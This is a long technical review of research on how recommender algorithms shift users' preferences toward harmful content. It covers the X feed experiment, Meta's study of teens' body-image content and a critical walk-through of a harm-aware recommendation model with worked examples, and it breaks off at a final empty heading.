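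Among moderates who received balanced recommendations, those who had started with a conservative video were no more or less likely to choose liberal videos afterwards than those who had started with a liberal one. They all chose from an equal mix, so a shift in taste should have shown up in their choices. This suggests that a single political video moves tastes much less than the halfway shift that Chee and colleagues usually assume for a safe item. The test is not very sensitive, though, because participants could judge a video's politics from its thumbnail only somewhat better than chance.

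These findings do not rule out effects that build up over months, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Unlike on a real platform, the recommendations also did not depend on participants' past viewing. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, so their results apply to ordinary policy debates. The topics where a shift in preferences would be most dangerous remain untested.

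### The experiment on X

The longest of the recent experiments found that an algorithm changed political attitudes, but only among some users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), working independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. At the start, 1,206 participants were using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

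The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
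| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on raised by 5.5 percentage points the share of users who considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. The algorithm did not change party loyalties or hostility between parties. However, in another experiment on X, which tested a remedy, re-ranking hostile posts did affect hostility during the 2024 US election campaign.

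Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, and the increase in activist accounts they followed came entirely from conservative ones. These choices also affected the chronological feed, where posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see posts from many of the same people.

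During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Removing an algorithm after years of use may do little, but the algorithm could still have had an effect when people first used it. An experiment on existing users can miss that effect if it has already shaped whom they follow.

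The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the two groups. In 2023, users had to opt in to the chronological feed, and people who did so may respond more to a change of feed. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other observed traits and found the same pattern, but they acknowledge that unobserved ones could still contribute. They also measured attitudes while participants were still on their assigned feeds, so the experiment does not show how long the new attitudes would last without the algorithm.

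A new follow does not necessarily reflect a change in taste. The algorithm may have made the user more receptive to conservative activists, or it may have introduced her to one she would have liked all along. Chee and colleagues' model excludes the second possibility because its users can choose any item in the catalogue without first having to discover it. Discovery alone cannot explain the new opinions about Trump and Ukraine, but these may reflect new beliefs about the facts rather than new preferences.

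The experiment also allows a rough comparison of the two main rules for preference change. Attraction predicts that conservative posts would make everyone more conservative, while biased assimilation predicts that they would push opponents further away. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. This fits neither rule neatly, but the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds only from 5.4% to 9.3%, so they had little to react to. Gauthier and colleagues also caution that the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

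The experiment is good evidence that a real feed can slightly change attitudes within weeks. The results depend on which posts X's algorithm favoured in 2023, so they may not apply to other platforms or to X at other times. They also don't show that anyone was harmed, because following a conservative activist is not harmful in itself.

### From changed preferences to harmful material

The evidence that shifted preferences lead people to harmful material is weaker. A 2020 study by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and others, summarised by Liu and colleagues, covered more than 330,000 videos from 349 YouTube channels and nearly 6 million people who had commented on them. People who commented on channels with milder forms of contrarian or right-wing politics were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" channels. Permitted videos may have made these people want more extreme ones, but people already moving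 towards the alt-right for other reasons may also have stopped at the milder channels on the way. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta study of posts that prominently displayed bodies, judged body types or touched on disordered eating. The posts broke no Instagram rule, although outside experts had told Meta that they might harm teenagers. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a fuller version of the story, reports that Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then classified samples of what they had seen on Instagram over three months. These body and eating posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using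 the app, compared with 3.3% for the rest. A broader set of sensitive posts, which included risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% for the rest.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made the teenagers feel worse or teenagers who already felt bad looked for them. Both could be true if a teenager lingers on a few posts because she is unhappy with her body and the recommender then shows her more. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them harmful content. She noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches. That makes it less likely that the teenagers found all the posts by searching, but a feed also responds to existing tastes.

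Even if the posts did cause the dissatisfaction, this would not show that they changed preferences. A teenager can feel worse about her body without wanting to see more posts about bodies. The study also recorded only what happened on Instagram, so it is more relevant to harm that builds up from permitted items than to harmful items people find elsewhere. It does show how little a filter may catch, since Meta's existing tools, built to find violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

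### What a better test would measure

To test the whole chain from recommendation to harm, researchers would need to vary the recommendations at random and record what participants do across the web, starting before the recommendations change. They could then compare how often people in each group find harmful material on their own. A browser extension can record much of this activity on a computer, but it may miss most of what people do on their phones.

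They would also need to measure tastes separately from opportunities. One way is to offer both groups the same items from time to time and compare their choices, as the balanced condition on the copy of YouTube did after a single video. Instead of harmful items, the test could use safe ones with similar profiles, such as the angry columns in the news feed example. If both groups then used the same feed for several weeks, further tests could show whether the difference in their choices faded.

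Detecting effects on rare outcomes requires large samples. If 9% of one group and 11% of the other visited a harmful source at least once, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment on X had fewer than 5,000 participants, and only 599 ran its browser extension at the end. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people even for half-hour sessions. A platform could easily enrol millions of users, but it would have data only on what they did on its own service unless they agreed to wider tracking.

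Researchers also cannot ethically give people a feed that they expect to cause harm, so the obvious alternative is to reduce the algorithm's influence on existing users. But the results from X suggest that this design is the most likely to miss the effect, because users keep the accounts they already follow. A better option would be to recruit people when they first join a platform and assign some to its ordinary feed and others to a less personalised one. Nobody would then get a riskier feed than the one they had signed up for, and researchers could observe people's tastes before the recommender changed them.

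## Harm measured as the chance of choosing harmful content

Such a test would count how often people find harmful material on their own. Chee and colleagues define harm as the probability that a person does this, and look for recommendations that keep it low without losing too many clicks. If tastes never change, a platform trying to limit harm should show exactly the same items as one trying only to maximize clicks.

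### The probability of harm

In each round of the model, the user either clicks on a recommendation or makes an organic choice, and their tastes then shift.

The click-through rate is again S / (S + c), where S is the combined score of the recommended items. With H for the combined score of the harmful items and T for that of the whole catalogue,

probability of harm = (1 − click-through rate) × H / T

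The probability of harm is the chance that she looks elsewhere multiplied by the chance that she then picks a harmful item, H/T, or the harmful share. For the news feed reader in the earlier example, these were initially about 50% and 15%, which gave the 7% probability of harm. A policy can lower this probability by getting her to click on its recommendations more often, or by shifting her tastes so that the harmful share falls.

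Both formulas rest on the multinomial logit rule. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) describes applications of the rule ranging from word prediction in language models to content selection in recommenders. Those applications involve a known list of options. The rule is a less realistic model of organic choice, because nobody compares every article on the web before reading one.

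Chee and colleagues then combine the two quantities into a single objective for the recommender to maximise:

click-through rate − λ × probability of harm

The weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how many clicks the platform would give up to prevent harm. If λ is 1, reducing harm by one percentage point is worth losing one percentage point of click-through rate. Chee and colleagues set λ to 100 in most of their experiments, so one percentage point of harm cancels out a rise in click-through rate from 0 to 100%.

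### Why the penalty changes nothing if tastes are fixed

With p for the click-through rate and h for the harmful share, the objective is

p − λh(1 − p) = (1 + λh)p − λh

If tastes are fixed, h is a constant, because it depends only on the user's profile and the catalogue. The policy can change only p, and the number multiplying p is positive, so the best policy is the one that gets the most clicks, whatever the value of λ. The click-through rate S/(S + c) rises with S, and the k highest-scoring candidates have the largest S, so top-k recommendation is optimal, which is Theorem 1 of the paper. Choosing randomly among several selections can't do better, because an average of click-through rates is never higher than the highest of them. The proof has "minimizes" at one point where it should have "maximizes", but the algebra is correct.

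The theorem also covers recommenders that include each candidate independently with some probability, as long as they show no more than k items on average. A fixed list is less obviously best in this setting. If people ignored single items but always clicked when they saw two, a recommender limited to one item on average would get more clicks by sometimes showing two. This can't happen under the multinomial logit rule, because an extra item adds fewer clicks to a long list than to a short one.

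The proof uses these diminishing returns. If the recommender shows two items only some of the time, we can raise the probability of showing one and lower the other's by the same amount. As we do this, the click-through rate follows a straight line or a curve that bends upwards, so it is highest at one of the two ends, where the recommender always shows one of the items or never shows one of them. Repeating this step eventually produces a fixed list, and the best fixed list is the top k items.

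Chee and colleagues treat the theorem as a warning. A platform could add an arbitrarily large penalty for harm to its objective and still recommend whatever people were most likely to click on. An auditor who found the penalty in the code might wrongly conclude that it affected the recommendations.

The result holds under some changes to the model. If harmful items were weighted by severity, h would become a weighted share but would still be constant. If some people who rejected the feed put their phones down instead of searching, h would shrink by a constant factor. The result fails if the filter lets some harmful items through, because a click on one recommendation could then be worse than a click on another.

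It also fails if tastes change, and Lankireddy and colleagues argue that they often do.

### Where tastes settle

Let p(v) be the probability that the user consumes item v, whether she clicks on it or finds it herself, and let α(v) be the strength of the item's pull. As before, β is the strength of the pull back to her inherent profile u₀. With Σ for a sum over all items, the attraction rule changes her profile u in one round by an average of

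Σ p(v)α(v)(v − u) + β(u₀ − u)

At a stationary profile, this average change is zero. Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in u gives

u = [βu₀ + Σ p(v)α(v)v] / [β + Σ p(v)α(v)]

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text has a slip in its denominator.

The stationary profile is therefore a weighted average of the user's inherent profile and the items she consumes. With the paper's usual weights, her inherent profile counts for 38% of the average if she consumes only harmful items, compared with the 23% calculated earlier for only safe items.

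The formula does not give u directly, because the probabilities on the right-hand side depend on u. Chee and colleagues solve it by iteration. They start with a guess for u, calculate the probabilities at that guess, and put them into the right-hand side to get a new guess. They repeat this until the guess stops changing, which means it satisfies the formula.

They then measure the click-through rate and the probability of harm at the stationary profile. The basis of Theorem 1 no longer holds, because different policies lead to different stationary profiles and h is no longer the same for all of them. A policy that gives up some clicks may therefore reduce h enough to be worthwhile.

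### A worked illustration

In this invented example, the best recommendation changes. Each profile is a single number. The catalogue has a harmful item with profile 2 and two safe items, A with profile 1.5 and B with profile −1.5. The user's inherent profile is 0.2, so she slightly prefers A. The recommender must choose one item and show it every time. The constant c is 0.5, every item has an attraction weight of 0.5, and the pull back to her inherent profile has a weight of 0.25.

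At her inherent profile, the scores are 1.49 for the harmful item, 1.35 for A and 0.74 for B. If the recommender shows A, she clicks on it with probability 1.35/1.85, or 73%. If she doesn't click, she picks the harmful item with probability 1.49/3.58, or 42%.

The iteration to find the stationary profile under A starts at 0.2. The average profile of the items she consumes is 1.389, so the next guess is (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.389)/0.75 = 0.992. The guess after that is 1.083, which is correct to three decimal places. Under B, the guesses are −0.238, −0.665, −0.870, −0.906 and −0.910.

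| Item shown | Tastes | Profile | Click-through rate | Harmful share | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed | 0.2 | 0.730 | 0.416 | 0.113 |
| B | Fixed | 0.2 | 0.597 | 0.416 | 0.168 |
| A | Stationary | 1.083 | 0.910 | 0.623 | 0.056 |
| B | Stationary | −0.910 | 0.887 | 0.037 | 0.004 |

With fixed tastes, A gets more clicks and leads to less harm, so it is the better choice for every λ, as Theorem 1 implies. At the stationary profiles, A still gets 2.4 percentage points more clicks, but its probability of harm is 5.2 points higher. B therefore becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 0.455, the ratio of these two differences before rounding.

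A platform that showed A would have little reason to suspect a problem. As the user's tastes changed, its click-through rate would rise and its probability of harm would halve, because she would look elsewhere less often. Showing no recommendations would be much worse, because her organic choices alone would take her to a profile of about 1.27, where 65% of them would be harmful. A is harmful only by comparison with B, and the platform would have to try or model B to discover the difference.

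The result depends on how far tastes can move. If the pull back to her inherent profile were strong enough to keep the user near 0.2, A would again be the better choice for any moderate λ. The case for B also assumes that tastes follow the attraction rule. Under biased assimilation, a user who leaned slightly towards A would move away from B whenever she consumed it.

### What happens on the way

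The guesses in the iteration are steps in a calculation, so they do not show how the user's tastes change over time. In each round of this example, her profile moves on average three-quarters of the way from its current value to the next guess. Under B, it goes from 0.2 to −0.13, then −0.46, then −0.72.

| Round | Probability of harm, A | Probability of harm, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.168 |
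| 2 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

B is worse than A for the first two rounds, and its total is not lower than A's until the fourth. The objective leaves out these early rounds because it measures harm only at the stationary profile.

The delay is short in this example because tastes change quickly. If every pull, including the pull back to the inherent profile, were a tenth as strong, the stationary profiles would be the same, since a common factor cancels out of the formula, but B would need roughly 20 rounds to catch up. Real tastes may well change at least this slowly, since a single political video had little effect on later choices in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. If users often leave a platform after a few weeks, choosing the policy with the best stationary profile could cause more harm than it prevents.

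These calculations also track only the average profile. A real user consumes one item at a time, and when attraction weights are large, a single choice can move her profile far from that average.

A user who has settled at −0.910 under B has only a 0.4% chance of making a harmful choice, but if she makes one, her profile jumps to about 0.82. B then appeals to her much less, and the chance that her next choice is also harmful is 37%. Including such relapses brings B's long-run probability of harm to roughly 2%, which is several times the figure in the first table but still well below A's, which hardly changes. With much weaker pulls, one choice would matter less and the average would be more accurate.

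### Is there only one stationary profile?

To compare policies by their stationary profiles, a designer needs to know that each policy leads to only one. Chee and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this in Theorem 2. Let R be the length of the longest item profile and U the length of the inherent profile, where length is the square root of the sum of a profile's squared entries. For a catalogue of n items, with d numbers in each profile, the condition is equivalent to

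3R² + RU < (α for safe items + β) / (5nd × α for harmful items)

When this condition holds, each step of the iteration is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed proportion. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stationary profile, and the iteration approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point.

The condition is extremely strict. In the film experiments, which use 100 films, 12 numbers per profile and the paper's usual weights, the right-hand side is about 0.0004. RU alone must be below this limit, and the inner product of an item profile and the inherent profile cannot exceed RU. Every film's initial score would therefore have to be within about 0.04% of 1, so the user would start with practically no preference among the films.

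One step of the proof also assumes that harmful items pull at least as strongly as safe ones, but in the paper's own settings they pull less strongly. Correcting this lowers the limit to about 0.00013.

Chee and colleagues claim that the condition still holds without loss of generality, because rescaling the profiles can satisfy it. They propose multiplying every item profile by a number below 1 and dividing the inherent profile by the same number, which leaves the initial scores unchanged. This reduces R² but doesn't change RU, so rescaling can't satisfy the condition if RU starts above the limit.

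Rescaling also changes how tastes develop. In the illustration, a factor of one-tenth gives profiles of 0.2 for the harmful item, 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, and an inherent profile of 2 for the user. Her first choice has the same probabilities as before, but everything she consumes now pulls her profile towards a number close to zero, so her tastes weaken without changing direction. At the new stationary profiles, A has a click-through rate of 0.691 and a probability of harm of 0.113, compared with 0.646 and 0.128 for B. The rescaled model therefore recommends A for every λ, which is the wrong item for the original user.

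A unique stationary profile in the rescaled model also does not guarantee a unique one in the original. In one example, the catalogue has one harmful item at 3 and one safe item at −3, which the recommender always shows to a user with an inherent profile of 0. All other settings match the illustration. Dividing the item profiles by 20 satisfies the condition, so the rescaled model has only one stationary profile.

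In the original model, a user's tastes could settle at a profile of either −2 or about 1.98. At −2 she almost never makes a harmful choice, while at 1.98 more than 99% of her choices are harmful. A user who starts at 0 moves towards −2 on average. But her first choice has a one in six chance of being harmful, which would take her to 1.5, and from there the average path leads to 1.98. The same policy could therefore be among the safest or the most dangerous, depending on one early choice.

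The method is still useful despite these problems. Each step of the iteration produces a weighted average of the inherent profile and the item profiles, so the guesses stay within a bounded region. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one stationary profile therefore always exists. A designer still needs to check whether there are others and whether the iteration converges. It can converge even when the condition fails: in the illustration with A and B, RU is 0.4, above the limit of 0.1, yet the iteration converges within a few steps. To look for other stationary profiles, a designer can run the iteration from many starting points, though this can miss some.

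### What the probability of harm leaves out

The definition counts every harmful choice equally, so reading one dubious health story counts as much as watching instructions for self-harm. It could fairly easily account for severity by giving each harmful item a weight and using the expected total weight of the items chosen instead of the probability of a harmful choice. The weights would be hard to agree on, but the rest of the method would work in much the same way.

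Time is harder to include because the definition gives the probability of harm per choice and doesn't account for how many choices a person makes or how long each one lasts. If a feed cut the probability from 11.3% to 5.6% but raised the number of choices from 10 a day to 30, the platform could report an improvement even though the expected number of harmful choices rose from about 1.1 to 1.7 a day.

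The measure leaves out harm that accumulates from permitted items. The several hundred dieting posts in the earlier example would count as clicks on safe items and improve the objective. Repeated exposure to harmful items would affect the objective only by changing the user's tastes, since her fiftieth harmful choice counts the same as her first.

The model also leaves out people who notice that a feed is changing them and use it less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models users who click less often to limit how far their opinions drift. If the recommended opinions are far enough from a user's original ones, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. In the illustration, B reduces harm only because the user keeps clicking on it. If she resented the change and stopped clicking, her organic choices would take her back towards 1.27 and a 65% probability of harm.

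This measure depends on how content is labelled. In their film experiments, Chee and colleagues count a film as harmful if the parental guide on IMDb, a film database, rates it "severe" in any of five categories, including profanity and frightening scenes. A horror film rated "severe" for frightening scenes would therefore count as harmful even to an adult who enjoys being frightened. Labels for news are even more open to dispute, and mistakes would have a wider effect than in ordinary moderation. If a platform wrongly labelled an accurate report as fabricated, it would remove the report from the feed, and its recommendation policy would also favour content that made people less interested in finding the report elsewhere.

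## Choosing recommendations by where preferences will settle

A platform that measures its recommendations by the probability of harm still has to find the ones that minimize it. The best items to show depend on where the user's tastes will settle, which in turn depends on the items she sees. Chee and colleagues prove that solving for one, then the other, and repeating until neither changes can fail badly. They propose a method that accounts for both at once.

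### Why alternating between policy and profile fails

Alternating optimisation starts from the user's inherent profile and finds the best policy for it. It then calculates the stationary profile that this policy leads to, finds the best policy for the new profile, and so on.

The weakness is that the policy step treats the user's tastes as fixed. It therefore always selects the top-k recommendations (Theorem 1) and never uses λ, the weight on harm.

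This happens in the earlier illustration with items A and B. The user slightly prefers A, so the method selects it. She then likes A even more, so the method selects A again and stops. At the stationary profiles, the objective is higher for B than for A by about 0.052λ − 0.024, so the method falls short by about 5 if λ is 100 and by about 52 if λ is 1,000.

In Theorem 3, Chee and colleagues prove the general result that alternating optimisation can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof uses a catalogue of three items and two unspecified large numbers. Setting these numbers to 10 and 2 is enough to show how the proof works. The user starts with the profile (10, 0, 0).

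| Item | Profile | Initial score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item (never shown) | (0, 2, −2) | 1 |
| Lookalike (safe) | (1, 2, −2) | 22,026 |
| Opposite (safe) | (0.99, −2, 2) | 19,930 |

At first, only the first number in each profile affects the user's choices, so she likes the two safe items about equally and has almost no interest in the harmful one. All three items pull her profile equally strongly, and nothing pulls it back to her inherent profile. The constant c is set so that she would initially click on the opposite 80% of the time.

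Alternating optimisation selects the lookalike because it scores slightly higher. As the user consumes it, she acquires the tastes it shares with the harmful item, and her profile settles at about (0.88, 2, −2). She still prefers the lookalike to the opposite, so the method stops there, with a 59% click-through rate and a 12% probability of harm. If the recommender had shown the opposite from the start, her profile would have settled at about (0.99, −2, 2), with a 61% click-through rate and practically no harm. The objective is about 0.02 + 0.12λ higher with the opposite.

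This gap can grow without limit only because λ can. For a given λ, every policy's objective value lies between −λ and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 + λ. In the example, the extra harm is 12 percentage points however large λ is.

The numbers in this construction can't satisfy Theorem 2's condition for a unique stationary profile, although Chee and colleagues say they can. With three items and three numbers per profile, the condition requires every item profile to be shorter than about 0.09, but the lookalike's first number alone makes its profile longer than 1.

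The error matters in practice because each safe item in the example can lead to either of two stationary profiles. Suppose the recommender shows the lookalike until the user's tastes have settled, then switches to the opposite. She ignores the opposite, and her own choices keep her profile near (0.66, 2, −2), where the probability of harm is 34%. The switch makes harm much more likely, although showing her the opposite first would have prevented almost all of it.

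Theorem 3 still holds. In the illustration with A and B, each item leads to only one stationary profile, and the gap also grows with λ.

### The gradient method

Chee and colleagues instead treat a policy as a list of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of showing one item and a 30% chance of another. They calculate the gradient, which is how fast the objective changes as each probability changes, and repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that improves the objective.

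This requires knowing how a small change in the policy affects the stationary profile, for which there is no explicit formula. There is only an equation that it must satisfy, u = F(π, u), where π is the policy and F is the weighted average of the inherent profile and the items the user consumes. If the policy changes by a small amount dπ, the profile must change by an amount du that keeps the equation true:

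du = F_π dπ + F_u du

Here F_π is the effect of the policy on F if tastes stay fixed, and F_u is the effect of tastes on F if the policy stays fixed. Collecting the terms in du gives

du = (I − F_u)⁻¹ F_π dπ

where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call this implicit differentiation. For a profile with a single number, it means dividing the direct effect by 1 − F_u.

Suppose the recommender in the illustration shows A half the time and B the other half. Showing B one percentage point more often directly lowers F by 0.008. Since F_u is about 0.52, the stationary profile falls by about twice as much, 0.017. It falls further than F because the first shift in taste makes the user choose B more often, which shifts her tastes again.

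The full gradient adds this effect to the policy's direct effect on clicks and harm. Alternating optimisation uses only the direct effect when it picks a policy.

The amount of computation depends on how the recommender fills its places. If it assigns a probability to every possible selection from 100 candidates, it needs 161,700 probabilities to fill three places and about 17 trillion to fill ten. If it decides independently whether to include each candidate, it needs only 100 probabilities, but must estimate the gradient by random sampling.

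A more serious problem is that the method can stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but far from the best. This would happen in the illustration if the search started from always showing A. The table uses a λ of 100.

| How often the recommender shows B | Click-through rate | Probability of harm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 91% | 5.6% | −4.7 |
| One time in 20 | 88% | 7.6% | −6.8 |
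| Half the time | 63% | 20.3% | −19.6 |
| Always | 89% | 0.4% | 0.5 |

Occasionally showing B increases harm, because the user mostly rejects it and searches for something else while her tastes still favour the harmful item. A search that accepts only small improvements would therefore never move away from A, whatever the value of λ. A cautious platform that tried B on a small share of recommendations would also wrongly conclude that B was more dangerous than A.

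To reduce this risk, Chee and colleagues run the search from nine starting policies and keep the best result. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. For a recommender that shows one item at a time, an additional check that takes little computation would be to calculate, for each safe item, the outcome of always showing that item.

### The film experiment

Chee and colleagues compared four methods on film data from MovieLens, and labelled films as harmful based on "severe" ratings in IMDb's parental guide. For each of five genres, they took the 100 most-rated films and a sample of 100 users. They inferred the film profiles and the users' inherent profiles from real ratings, then used the model to simulate all the behaviour, so no real person responded to the recommendations.

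The recommender showed one film at a time, and λ was 100. The table gives averages for three of the genres. "Initial tastes" means always showing the film that best matches the inherent profile.

| Genre | Method | Click-through rate | Probability of harm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Gradient | 81.0% | 5.5% | −4.69 |
| | Alternating | 77.4% | 7.0% | −6.27 |
| | Initial tastes | 77.8% | 7.1% | −6.28 |
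| | Random | 48.7% | 16.2% | −15.68 |
| Science fiction | Gradient | 81.2% | 3.7% | −2.93 |
| | Alternating | 74.2% | 5.5% | −4.77 |
| | Initial tastes | 74.9% | 5.4% | −4.62 |
| | Random | 38.5% | 12.9% | −12.49 |
| Fantasy | Gradient | 64.9% | 3.4% | −2.75 |
| | Alternating | 66.2% | 3.4% | −2.76 |
| | Initial tastes | 60.3% | 4.0% | −3.43 |
| | Random | 22.3% | 8.2% | −7.96 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 77%, compares the gradient method with random recommendations for science fiction. Random recommendations are a weak benchmark in this model because users reject most of them and look for films themselves.

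Compared with alternating optimisation, the gradient method improved the objective by 39% for science fiction, 25% for action and 0.2% for fantasy. These percentages depend on λ, so the changes in the probability of harm are easier to interpret. That probability fell by about a third for science fiction and a fifth for action, and barely changed for fantasy.

Chee and colleagues also write that the gradient method achieved more clicks and less harm than its competitors in every genre, but in their results for fantasy, alternating optimisation had the higher click-through rate.

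In the other four genres, the gradient method reduced harm and also got more clicks than the other methods. Those methods choose films for a user's current tastes and miss the ones she would come to like more, so they get fewer clicks in the long run. The result therefore doesn't show that harm can be prevented without losing clicks. To estimate any clicks lost fairly, we would need to compare the gradient method with a version of itself that ignores harm.

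Chee and colleagues ran this version by setting λ to zero, and the probability of harm was lower than with the penalty. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the search may have missed the best policies. It must have missed at least some of them, because the best policy for a λ of zero has the most clicks. If it also caused less harm than the policy for a λ of 100, it would be the better choice at both values. Click-through rates and harm changed little as λ increased. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore seems to come from anticipating how tastes will change rather than from the penalty.

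### When the gradient method helps

The gradient method's advantage shrank as the pull back to the inherent profile became stronger. This makes sense because planning for where a user's tastes will settle brings little benefit when the recommender can barely change them.

The advantage also shrank as harmful films became more attractive relative to safe ones, until the gradient method did no better than alternating optimisation. In the main experiment, harmful films were only half as attractive as safe ones. If real harmful material is more attractive than the alternatives, the results in the table are too optimistic.

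A larger c, which makes users more likely to reject recommendations, increased the gradient method's advantage. For each genre, Chee and colleagues aimed to choose the c that caused the most harm while keeping alternating optimisation's click-through rate above 50%. In action, adventure and science fiction, a higher c than the one they used would have caused more harm and still met this rule. Their choice of c therefore doesn't appear to have exaggerated the gradient method's advantage.

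The gradient method remained the best of the four when the recommender showed as many as ten action films at a time. The calculations reached a stationary profile within ten iterations in every case, even when Theorem 2's condition did not hold. Simulations of the average change in tastes, starting from the inherent profile, ended within 0.001 of the stationary profile, which supports the calculation of the average profile.

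The experiment unrealistically lets a simulated user choose the same film in every round without tiring of it. With real users, a policy that works by showing one film forever might need many similar films. Some genres may have few safe films that users like and that differ enough from the harmful ones, which could explain why the method gained so little in fantasy.

### Recommenders as control systems

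Control theory studies how to steer a system that keeps changing in response to its inputs, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Several papers from 2026 apply it to recommenders to address two problems that the gradient method leaves open: how to guarantee that the chosen policy is the best one, and what happens to users before their tastes settle.

De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the approach with users whose opinions lie between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each opinion moves part of the way towards the content. Two groups that start just above and just below 0.5 end up at opposite extremes. To counter this, the recommender sometimes picks content at random. In simulations with 100 users over 30 steps, more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement.

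Making 20% of recommendations random shrinks the gap between the groups only from 1 to 0.8, unless random content happens to push someone across the middle. The average recommendation to the upper group becomes 0.9, so opinions in that group settle around 0.9 instead of 1, while the lower group settles around 0.1 instead of 0. De Pasquale and colleagues describe random mixing as crude and suggest requiring some exposure to each viewpoint, then choosing the most relevant items that meet the requirement.

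*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) presents a more elaborate design. In its model, users influence one another and hold opinions on several related topics. The objective rewards recommendations that match users' opinions, as a stand-in for engagement. It penalises extreme opinions, departures from the opinions users would hold without the recommender, very strong recommendations, and large differences between the recommendations that connected users receive. These rewards and penalties are summed over time, so harm that occurs before opinions settle also counts against a policy.

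For one user and one topic, the opinion x changes at the rate

a(x₀ − x) + (r − x)

where x₀ is the user's inner belief, a is the strength of her attachment to it, and r is the recommended stance. This is a continuous version of attraction with a pull back to inherent tastes. If x₀ is zero, the cost that the recommender minimises at each moment is

Qx² − Exr + Wr²

Here E is the weight on engagement and W is the weight on strong recommendations. Q combines the penalties for extreme opinions and for departures from the user's natural opinion.

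For a given opinion x, the recommendation that minimizes the cost is r = Ex/(2W), and the resulting cost is (Q − E²/(4W))x². If E² is less than 4QW, this cost is positive and grows as the opinion becomes more extreme, so the recommender does better when opinions stay moderate. If E² is greater than 4QW, the cost is negative and falls further as the opinion becomes more extreme, so the recommender does better when opinions are extreme.

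For example, if Q and W are 1 and a is 0.5, the engagement weight must be less than 2. If it is 3, the recommender can hold the user at any opinion x by recommending 1.5x, at a cost of −1.25x². This cost is a hundred times more negative at an opinion of 10 than at an opinion of 1, and it keeps falling without limit as the opinion becomes more extreme. So no best policy exists, even though the objective includes a penalty for extreme opinions.

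*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines other problems that can arise when the engagement weight is too high. In some cases, a cost-minimising policy exists but lets opinions grow without limit. In others, policies can approach the lowest possible cost but never reach it. If some combinations of opinions incur no cost, the best policy may be to do nothing while they become more extreme. Constant influences, such as users' inner beliefs, can also prevent the standard method from producing a policy, or leave an existing instability in place.

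This version adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion, but the penalty does not always help. In the single-user case, it can correct an objective that overweights engagement only if E is less than Q + W. In the example above, E is 3 and Q + W is 2, so no penalty of this kind would be large enough.

*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) shows how to find the best policy when the weights are safe, by splitting the problem into two standard ones. The first is to find the best opinions and recommendations to settle at, which has a unique solution. The second is to find the best way for the recommender to respond to users' current opinions to guide them there. The resulting policy may require data on every user's opinions to make a recommendation to any one user,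 so the paper also develops approximations that use less information, with some loss of performance.

These guarantees are much stronger than any available for the gradient method, but they apply to a simpler problem. The models include no harmful items or organic choices, so a feed that moved the news reader slightly towards a site of fabricated stories would incur only a small penalty, even if that shift was enough to make her visit it. The models also assume that the recommender can offer any stance at any strength, whereas a real platform has to choose from the posts it has.

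The three papers extend Rossi, Polderman and Frasca's 2021 model of a single user. They don't extend or test Chee and colleagues' model, so they provide no evidence on whether its predictions about harmful choices are right.

### What a platform would need to know

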